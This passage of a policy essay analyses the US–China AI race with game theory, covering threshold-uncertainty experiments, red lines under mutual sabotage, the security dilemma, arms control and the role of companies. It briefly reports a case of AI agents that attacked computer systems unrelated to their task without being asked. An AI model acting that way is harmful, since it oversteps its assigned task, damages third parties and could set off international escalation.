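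Salami tactics explain much of this. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, so a war might have killed a vast number of people, and no single North Korean step seemed to justify one. In early 2003 the United States was also preparing to invade Iraq.

But these steps were not small or ambiguous. North Korea announced several of them, and anyone could tell whether it had left the treaty or expelled the inspectors. The most alarming step before 2002, the unloading of the reactor, brought it close to war with the United States and led to a deal that delayed the plutonium programme for years. A government can tell when its rival has crossed a clear line, but it will act only if it would rather respond than live with the result, and by 2006 the United States evidently preferred to live with it.

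### The brink as a slope

A crisis, like the AI race, has no clear cliff edge. Schelling rejected the image of a cliff, where a person can stand safely at the edge, look down and decide whether to jump. He described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, like the ground under his two roped climbers. Because the slope is uneven, neither the people on it nor the onlookers can be sure how great the risk is or how much another step would add. The danger in Cuba grew in this way, and no one could have named the order or the hour at which war became likely.

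This objection removes only the part of the contrast between crises and the AI race that concerns risk. In the Cuban missile crisis, the risk of war was a matter of degree, but the action that would end the crisis was clear. Khrushchev could remove the missiles or leave them, and Soviet ships could turn back from the blockade or sail on. In the AI race, the action is a matter of degree too. A company might delay a model, train a smaller one or spend more time on testing, and its rivals could argue about whether any of these counts as swerving.

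Brinkmanship also depends on both sides recognising the risk. In October 1962, Soviet and American leaders each knew that a nuclear war would be a disaster and that it was becoming more likely. That fear gave them a reason to step back. AI developers disagree about how dangerous their work is, and some expect the next step to be safe, so they have no such fear to hold them back.

### Experiments with hidden thresholds

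Even if all the developers agreed that disaster lay ahead, they might not stop in time, because they would not know where it was. Economists have studied this problem in climate change, where scientists expect that warming could pass a tipping point but cannot say exactly where it is. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, argued that countries can easily use treaties to stay short of a known threshold when they have a lot to gain from avoiding it, but that cooperation usually collapses when they are uncertain where the threshold is. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change his results.

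In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the theory with 500 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and another €20 that they could not spend. Their first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid each group member €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15.

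Each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. The players then chose their contributions at the same time. They played for real only once, after five practice rounds with different partners.

When the threshold is known to be 150 chips, a group can reach it if each player gives 15, which costs €6. A player who expects the others to do this has no reason to give less, since they would save at most €6 and lose €15. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, because no one can reach the threshold alone. The players therefore face a coordination problem. They all prefer reaching 150, and each will do their share if they trust the others to do theirs.

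Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05 from the chip, so the buyer spends €1 to get €0.20. The ten players together get €2 from the same chip, so the group would gain if everyone kept buying, but each player does better by leaving it to the others. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the catastrophe is just as bad as before.

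The width of the range determines which game the players are in. If the range is *w* chips wide, a chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*. With a loss of *X*, a price of *c* and a direct payment of *b*, the chip is worth buying if *X*/*w* + *b* is at least *c*, or

*w* ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*).

In the experiment, this comes to 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested one known threshold and four ranges with the same average.

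| Threshold | Buyer's return on a €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None for certain; one group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

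The change comes between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicts. At ranges of 20 or more, where the theory predicts that players will give nothing, they still gave some chips, but mostly cheap ones, which were never enough.

People also found it harder to agree on a target when the threshold was uncertain, because they lost the focal point that a known threshold provides. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), 83% of players proposed exactly 150 chips when they knew that was the threshold. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the only safe total was 200, and just 29% proposed it.

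The same paper compares these results with a game in which damage is gradual, with no threshold. Groups in that game gave 49 chips on average, against 77 with an uncertain threshold and 151 with a known one. Warning people about a catastrophe at some unknown point seems to make them more careful, but nine of the ten groups with the uncertain threshold were still certain to suffer the catastrophe.

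An obvious remedy is to learn more about the threshold along the way. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 240 people in Western Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). Participants played in groups of six. Each started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, they lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

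Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain. The wider warning did not help, and groups that received it had a 38% chance. Groups that received the narrower warning had a 61% chance, but with only ten groups in each version, Hurlstone and colleagues could not rule out luck as the reason for the improvement. They had firmer evidence that the narrower warning made people contribute more in the second half of the game.

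Even after the narrow warning, only two groups in ten reached the $132 that would have made them safe. Groups would have reached it if each player had contributed $2 more than an equal share of $120. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range, where they still had a 50% chance of disaster.

The uncertain groups did much better here than in Magdeburg, but partly because their range started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk somewhat. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that a warning may come too late, because the best way to locate a threshold is to get close to it.

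AI developers are much further from a shared estimate than any of these players were. They do not agree on what to measure, let alone on a value to within 10%. If Barrett's theory carries over to AI, arguments about how bad an AI catastrophe would be may matter less for cooperation than arguments about where the danger begins.

In the experiments, everyone knew that crossing the threshold would hurt them all equally. An AI developer may instead hope that crossing it will bring an enormous prize, which would give it a reason to get there first. This is the largest difference between the experiments and the AI race, and it makes the race look worse. The race looks better in other ways, because there are fewer leading AI developers than players in a Magdeburg group, and they can respond to each other over years. The experiments are good evidence that an uncertain limit is a weak basis for restraint,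 but we cannot infer from them how far AI developers would go.

### The dispute over AI red lines

Rivals who cannot find the natural threshold could agree on an artificial one. Barrett writes that when countries know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, the danger itself is enough to enforce their agreement. When they do not, they have to supply the penalty themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to help protect the ozone layer. A red line, a stated limit whose crossing is meant to bring a response, could do the same for AI by attaching a penalty to a known point when rivals don't know where the danger begins.

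Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs an agreed red line so that states know when to carry out the sabotage they threaten. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that it has none. AI has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, they ask, at what level of AI should China object? They call this a "salami slicing problem". They also note that building a nuclear weapon is a clear and visible red line for states outside the official nuclear powers. North Korea took thirteen years to cross that line in full view of its opponents, so even a clear line may not be enough.

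In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis gives three requirements for a red line. It must be impossible to reach the dangerous outcome without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both sides must be able to say clearly what it is. He thinks MAIM fails mainly on these points. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published *Refining MAIM*, favours a halt to advanced AI development.

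Hendrycks, one of MAIM's originators, has proposed drawing the line at automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors with little or no human labour. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react. It is also hard to tell when such automation has begun, because each new model speeds up its developers' work a little more. Even METR's evaluators, who saw internal information, could give only a wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic. A foreign government that drew its line at a doubling of the usual rate of progress could not know whether the company had crossed it.

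Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the line is useful because it concerns fully autonomous research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. They also expect rivals to have time to intervene before anyone reaches superintelligence, which Abecassis doubts. Their more important argument is that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

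These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A cyberattack that blacks out a country has visible victims, so everyone knows what sort of act is forbidden, and only how bad an attack must be is vague. A vague law works because a court can eventually decide what it means, but states have no such court. The absence of an attack on the power grid also does not prove that the threat prevented one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague to be useful, such as a threat to sabotage anything that counts as "AGI". They want governments to make the limits more precise through continuing talks.

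The formula from Magdeburg gives their position some support, because the range of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss. If players stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the dividing line would move from about 16 chips to 105, and a threshold that could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 would no longer put them in a prisoner's dilemma. A severe enough penalty may therefore deter people even if they are unsure where the limit is. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15, so they did not test this prediction.

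The penalty also has to be likely. If the players thought there was only a 15% chance of losing the €100, it would influence them no more than a sure loss of €15. A vague line backed by sabotage has this weakness, because when it is unclear whether a rival has crossed the line, a government reluctant to risk war has an excuse to do nothing, and its rival knows this. Schelling's remedy of occasionally overreacting would make the threat more believable, but an unpredictable strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could itself start a war.

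Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited sabotage could show a rival that it has gone too far when talks have failed to do so. This might work between governments that interpret the sabotage correctly. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both continued more slowly. He admits that the sample is limited, but it suggests that sabotage could become a routine part of racing and would then no longer show a rival that it has gone too far.

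### Candidate lines

A workable red line must be visible to rivals, simple enough to state without long argument, and far enough from the danger to leave time for a response. The red lines proposed for AI tend to do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is probably the simplest basis for an agreed limit. The European Union's AI Act already treats general-purpose models as potentially posing systemic risks if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Round numbers like this make good focal points even when they are arbitrary. Schelling noted that the countries funding a relief agency in the 1940s discussed complicated formulas at length, then settled on contributions of exactly 1% of national product. A compute limit can also be set well below the point of danger, and very large training runs need large data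 centres, which are difficult to hide.

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective over time because the same amount of compute produces more capability. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could stay under the limit and train a model that would once have needed nine times as much compute. Abecassis points out that developers can also improve a model considerably after the main training run. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would reopen the bargaining each time, and after two revisions the limit would no longer be an obvious place to stop.

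Abecassis would set the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chip factories are few and conspicuous, and nobody can train a frontier model without chips. A limit there would be the easiest to monitor, but he acknowledges that it would also prevent much harmless and valuable AI development.

Automated AI research is closer to the danger, and a ban on it is fairly simple to express. "No AI research without people" is more like "no gas" than like a limit on compute. But a company could keep a few people to approve decisions they barely understand, and insist that it had not crossed the line. Governments would then have to specify how much human involvement is enough, which would make the limit a matter of degree again. Rivals would also need to know what was happening inside the company, since the same computers could be serving customers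 or designing the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor. This would be easier to check, because a date is simpler to agree on than a degree of autonomy.

A line based on dangerous capabilities would come closest to what people fear. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology alongside autonomous research. Testers can measure such abilities once a model exists, but Abecassis notes that developers have not been able to predict them reliably in advance. General improvements tend to bring several capabilities at once, so a company that wanted only a better programmer might also build a better hacker. It would then have crossed the line unintentionally, and the dangerous model would already exist. A rival could confirm the result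 only by testing the model.

The limits that are easiest to see are therefore furthest from the danger. A government that adopted them would have to give up the most useful AI and threaten force over activities that do not look like threats, such as building a data centre.

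## Telling investment from escalation

When the United States blockaded Cuba, Moscow knew at once that the move was hostile, because a blockade, like a nuclear alert, has no everyday use. Investment in AI is harder to interpret. A company may order chips and build data centres and power plants simply to serve its customers, but the same machines could also plan cyberattacks or design weapons. A government that sees a rival building them has to guess why, and underestimating the threat could be dangerous.

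### The security dilemma

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, considered whether Britain should build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He wrote that if only one country built a railway, it would gain a considerable advantage, defensive for Britain or offensive for Russia. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He still favoured building, because that outcome was better than letting Russia build alone.

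Jervis quotes this memo in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Nicholson also assumed that a British railway would be defensive and a Russian one offensive, although either could carry troops to the border.

This is an example of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. It can arise even if neither state wants a war, because states can take few precautions that don't worry other states.

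Jervis argues that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. It almost disappears when states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other and get early warning when another state is preparing to attack. They can also agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking.

Diplomats between the world wars argued at length about whether anyone could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly one or the other, even if nobody could draw an exact line. A fort, for example, is defensive because it can't be used to invade another country.

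Few AI investments are as clearly defensive as a fort. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into a rival's systems. Even protecting a data centre can look threatening. Jervis notes that under nuclear deterrence, when neither side can protect its cities, defending them counts as offensive, because a state that could protect its own could attack without fearing retaliation. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a data centre buried too deep to sabotage would cause the same worry.

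Jervis notes that states worry more about a rival's railways and ports when these have no commercial value, since only a military motive could explain them. By this test, a data centre should cause less alarm than a missile silo. But a commercial motive does not rule out a military one, so it cannot fully reassure a rival.

How a government interprets an ambiguous move also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Some American advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest will see a rival's lead as those supporters did, and will find it hard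 to ignore even an ordinary-looking data centre.

Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AI could do for its military. He doubts that the American government could do much to lower expectations, because companies attract investment by raising them.

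### The dead zone for arms control

Rivals who cannot judge a technology from outside could agree to inspections. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether this works depends on two features of the technology. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors need to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors could discover.

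Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
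| **Many uses** | Warships: agreements without inspections | Spacecraft since 1970: talks, but no new agreement |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone" for arms control because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating there would also reveal too much about everything else, so states reject them. An inspector at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not expect them to learn much about the country's other defences.

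Rockets became easier to limit by agreement over time. When the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while larger space rockets still took off from open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit long-range missiles.

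Spacecraft became harder to limit by treaty because one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks about banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked that the ban cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such arguments, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

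Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. To find out what a model is for, an inspector might need to see its code, its training data and how its owner uses it. A bank, a hospital and an air force could all use the same model, so inspecting one use could expose the others.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nobody has a measurement that would show what an AI model might do, comparable to the one inspectors used to tell Soviet missiles apart. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, and inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off.

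The historical evidence bears only indirectly on AI. Only five of the cases that Vaynman and Volpe studied fall into the dead zone, and one of them is motor vehicles, which states may never have much wanted to limit. They also left out technologies such as electricity that improve weapons without being weapons, partly because states had little reason to restrict them. AI is mostly this kind of technology, so their forecast extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. Still, the problem they identify does not depend on the sample. If the only convincing inspection of an AI company would reveal its most valuable secrets, its government will be very reluctant to allow it.

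### A cartel of states and companies

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments, which probably cannot control AI itself, could at least make its military uses easier to recognise. The leading states and companies would form a cartel with common standards for AI in weapons. These might require military systems to carry a hidden digital mark, run on special chips or stay on isolated networks. Members would audit each other and supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards.

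Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from companies that stayed out. American chemical companies accepted the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The history of rockets offers some support, since missiles and space launchers became distinguishable through choices about design and deployment. But the superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, not to help inspectors. A separation is likely to last if the armed forces want it anyway, and they have their own reasons to keep secret systems on isolated networks. In other respects they are moving the opposite way. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to use frontier models in military applications.

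Marking military systems would also do little to catch cheating, because a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave it unmarked. Inspectors could not assume that an unmarked model was civilian, so they would again have to examine civilian systems to find the weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their cartel needs conditions in which no member can keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from cheating, and the first to reach artificial general intelligence cannot eliminate its rivals. The people most afraid of the AI race tend to reject these assumptions. They worry less about a model inside a missile than about a commercial model that can build its own successor, and a label on the missile would not reduce that risk. The cartel seems more useful for limiting military uses of AI than for reassuring governments about the race as a whole.

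### The Anglo-German naval race

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany had a much easier time telling investment from escalation than AI rivals do, because battleships had no civilian use and Germany published its building plans. Even so, ordinary procurement decisions caused a panic.

Laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to a fleet with about two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three of Britain's. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted the fleet to give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and so make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. Britain was more worried about France and Russia until well after 1906, the year it launched HMS *Dreadnought*. This battleship was so powerful that it made existing ones obsolete, including those Germany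 had just paid for. Germany began building dreadnoughts too. A 1906 law provided for three large ships a year, and a 1908 law raised this to four a year for the next four years.

The planned size of Germany's fleet was public. In 1910 a minister told the House of Commons that German law provided for 38 battleships, 20 armoured cruisers and 144 destroyers in 1920, according to Hansard (1910), the record of debates in Parliament. The British were worried about how fast Germany would reach those numbers.

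In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, said that Germany was building faster than planned. The Spectator (1909) reported that Germany had ordered four battleships from the 1909 programme the previous autumn and had already laid the keel of one. McKenna also pointed to the growing capacity of Krupp, which made guns and armour, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. His most alarming statement was probably his admission that "we do not know, as we thought we did, the rate" of German construction. An opponent read those words back to him a year later (Hansard, 1910).

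The German government said it had promised some contracts early to stop shipbuilders from pushing up prices. According to a question in Hansard (1909), it also declared that it would not speed up the programme or have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. The opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, assumed that the acceleration would continue, and The Spectator (1909) published his much higher forecasts. The table compares the predictions with the number of German dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers, that had entered service.

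| Date | Prediction | German dreadnoughts in service |
|---|---|---|
| December 1910 | 13 (Balfour) | 5 |
| April 1912 | 13, possibly 17 (McKenna) | 9 |
| July 1912 | 21, possibly 25 (Balfour) | 11 |
| End of 1912 | No 13th ship before then (German government) | 13 |

Even counting battleships requires agreement on when a ship should be included. History Learning Site lists 13 German battleships by 1912, excluding battlecruisers, apparently because it counts ships from their launch, a year or more before they were ready. But by any reasonable count, Germany's fleet was smaller than Balfour had feared.

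By the time this was clear, Britain had already responded by ordering eight dreadnoughts under the 1909 programme instead of the four first planned. In 1910 McKenna asked for £40.6 million for the navy and told MPs that only the "imperative needs" of national security could justify so much (Hansard, 1910).

Long building times made it hard to wait for better information. McKenna explained the following year that Britain had timed its new ships to meet the strength it expected to need in the spring of 1914 (Hansard, 1911). A navy that waited until its rival's ships were finished would have had nothing ready to match them. The long race gave Britain years to respond, but it had to choose its response years ahead, based only on forecasts.

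Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German fleet really was an instrument against Britain. Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. He overlooked the British navy's ability to seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well. Britain was more mistaken about how fast Germany was building ships and how threatening the British navy looked than about the German fleet's purpose.

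Talks did not help when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, while Germany was preparing another navy law. Each side wanted a limit that favoured itself. Britain wanted to maintain its naval superiority for less money, and Tirpitz blocked any compromise. A proposal to freeze AI development today would meet the same objection, since it would preserve the American lead. Hatz describes a similar reaction to the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to secure American dominance.

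The outcome of the naval race between Britain and Germany was clear by 1914, whatever the race contributed to the outbreak of war that year. Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships without inspections, because each could see what the others were building.

The comparison with AI fails here. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so a false alarm could last only until the ships failed to appear. A government can count a rival's data centres, but the count does not show what the machines are doing or how much the rival's methods have improved. A false alarm about a secret AI project could last much longer, because a lack of evidence may mean only that the project is well hidden.

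In another way, AI should cause less alarm than the German fleet did. A battleship is only for fighting, so the British could find no innocent explanation for the fleet as a whole. Companies have obvious reasons to build data centres even if no government is thinking about war.

### AI spending and chip controls

There is a strong commercial explanation for today's AI spending. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of about $500 billion that year, much of it on AI data centres. These companies justify their data centres by the revenue they expect, whereas McKenna had to justify his battleships by the needs of national security. Chinese companies give similar reasons for spending much smaller sums. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

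American officials weaken this explanation when they describe the same data centres as part of a race the country must not lose. A Chinese analyst who might have seen a business investment then has good reason to see a national programme. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes this argument about proposals for an American crash programme to build decisive AI. Such a programme could lead China to start its own, creating the race it was meant to answer.

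Export controls are harder to explain as innocent. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department said China was using such technology to modernise its military, including its nuclear forces, and to commit human rights abuses. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and Chinese leaders describe American policy in general as containment.

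Both descriptions can be accurate. The controls are meant to protect the United States by keeping China's AI weaker than it would otherwise be, which also makes them threatening to China. They are a clearer signal than a data centre by Jervis's commercial test, because they reduce American companies' sales, so the government must have a motive other than commercial gain.

That signal has since become less clear. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to consider such sales case by case. A limit that the government will relax for a share of the revenue looks less like a vital protection. But China may not feel reassured. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying a weaker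 Nvidia chip, and China could see renewed sales as an attempt to keep it dependent on American suppliers. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, since a suspicious audience can nearly always find some action that seems to prove it right.

The two governments have also exchanged roles. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. China said the controls would protect its national security, and American officials called them economic coercion. Each government seems to recognise the threat in the other's controls easily. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, China suspended its controls for a year.

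### Is it an arms race?

The scholars in Hatz's review who reject the term "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology have a point about what the competitors gain. Matching a rival's investment in AI is not wasteful in the way that matching its battleships was. Britain and Germany each paid for more ships without becoming much safer, whereas the better models that American and Chinese companies build can help both countries write software or develop medicines.

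The name "arms race" may also mislead people about how the race could end. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, prefers "suicide race". His reason is that the winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, whereas he expects both sides to lose massively if either builds an AI it cannot control.

One reply is that part of the competition plainly is an arms race. Contractors already sell AI systems that assign drones to tasks and suggest targets, as Fujimoto and Benz describe, and rival armed forces will want to match them. A stronger reply, based on the security dilemma, is that if a rival cannot tell what a data centre is for, the centre's many peaceful uses make a military one harder to rule out. Railways were also a general-purpose technology, but this did not reassure Nicholson.

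"Arms race" is therefore a poor description of what most AI companies are doing, though governments may still react as if they were in one. Hatz notes that some researchers use "technology race" instead. One such model combines the security dilemma with the race to win a patent. It finds that competition is especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched, and that spending on safety can even increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

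## Companies as the players

The game of chicken assumes two drivers who each control a car. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev came fairly close to this, although their forces did several dangerous things that neither leader had ordered. The AI race is much further from it, because companies do most of the development and a government that wanted to slow down would first have to make the companies slow down.

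### Acts that nobody ordered

On 27 October 1962, the deputies of General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had a U-2 shot down over the island, a decision he had reserved for himself. They could not reach him, and they gave the order because they expected an American attack and did not want the plane's pictures of their positions to get back to Washington.

Kennedy's advisers did not know who had ordered the U-2 shot down, and some thought Moscow had decided to escalate. Earlier in the week they had agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down a U-2, but Kennedy chose to wait.

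American ships forced the submarine B-59 to surface that day. Washington had told Moscow that practice depth charges would be a signal to surface, but the submarine's officers apparently never received the message. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, a senior officer named Vasily Arkhipov helped calm the captain. Other Soviet submariners doubted parts of this story, so how close B-59 came to firing is uncertain.

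The U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace had been collecting air samples near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

These incidents fit Schelling's account of brinkmanship, but both leaders had nearly full control over the decisions that ended the crisis. Soviet ships turned back when Moscow ordered them to, and Soviet crews dismantled the missiles despite Fidel Castro's furious objections.

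An AI company could cause a similar incident without its government's knowledge, and perhaps without meaning to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small. If the targets had been Chinese power companies, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether a company had lost control of its software or the American government was attacking them. Kennedy's advisers faced a similar puzzle, but they knew that the missile crew worked for Moscow.

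International law generally holds a state responsible for a private company's actions only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Politicians tend to use a looser standard. In 2025 the chairman of a House committee on China called DeepSeek's app a weapon in the Communist Party's arsenal, although a hedge fund founder owns the company. Beijing could judge American companies in the same way.

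### Several companies at once

If an agreement to hold back needs five companies, and each is independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With two companies, it would be 81%. For the chance of all five complying to reach 90%, each would have to be about 98% likely to comply.

Companies watch each other, so their decisions are not fully independent. If all five always did the same thing, the chance that none fails would be 90%. If no two ever failed together, it would be only 50%. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI labs all publicly endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than adopting one, and companies that copy each other's restraint may also copy the first one to abandon it.

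It also matters which company fails to comply. The others could probably ignore a company two years behind, but if the leader kept going, they would have little reason to wait.

Companies race each other as well as the rival country. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, OpenAI's investors may lose a great deal, but the United States loses little because Americans can use either company's models. A truce between the United States and China would not end this rivalry.

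Even the person in charge of a company may not fully control it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not make its decision last. Employees can also press a company to slow down. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

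Many insiders say that no company can solve this problem alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, argues that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) dates the letter to 28 July and says the signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. The letter now has 1,171 signatures.

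The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, who have as much influence over the pace of AI as almost anyone. It suits them to blame competition for decisions they make themselves. But they also asked for limits on their own companies, which is some evidence that they were sincere.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Formal models of the race often leave companies out. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats two countries as the players and assumes that each country's companies follow its priorities. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk.

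The first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B* because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

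The table shows the expected payoffs if *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 30% and *c* is 10, with Country 1's first.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, which arises in the model whenever

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

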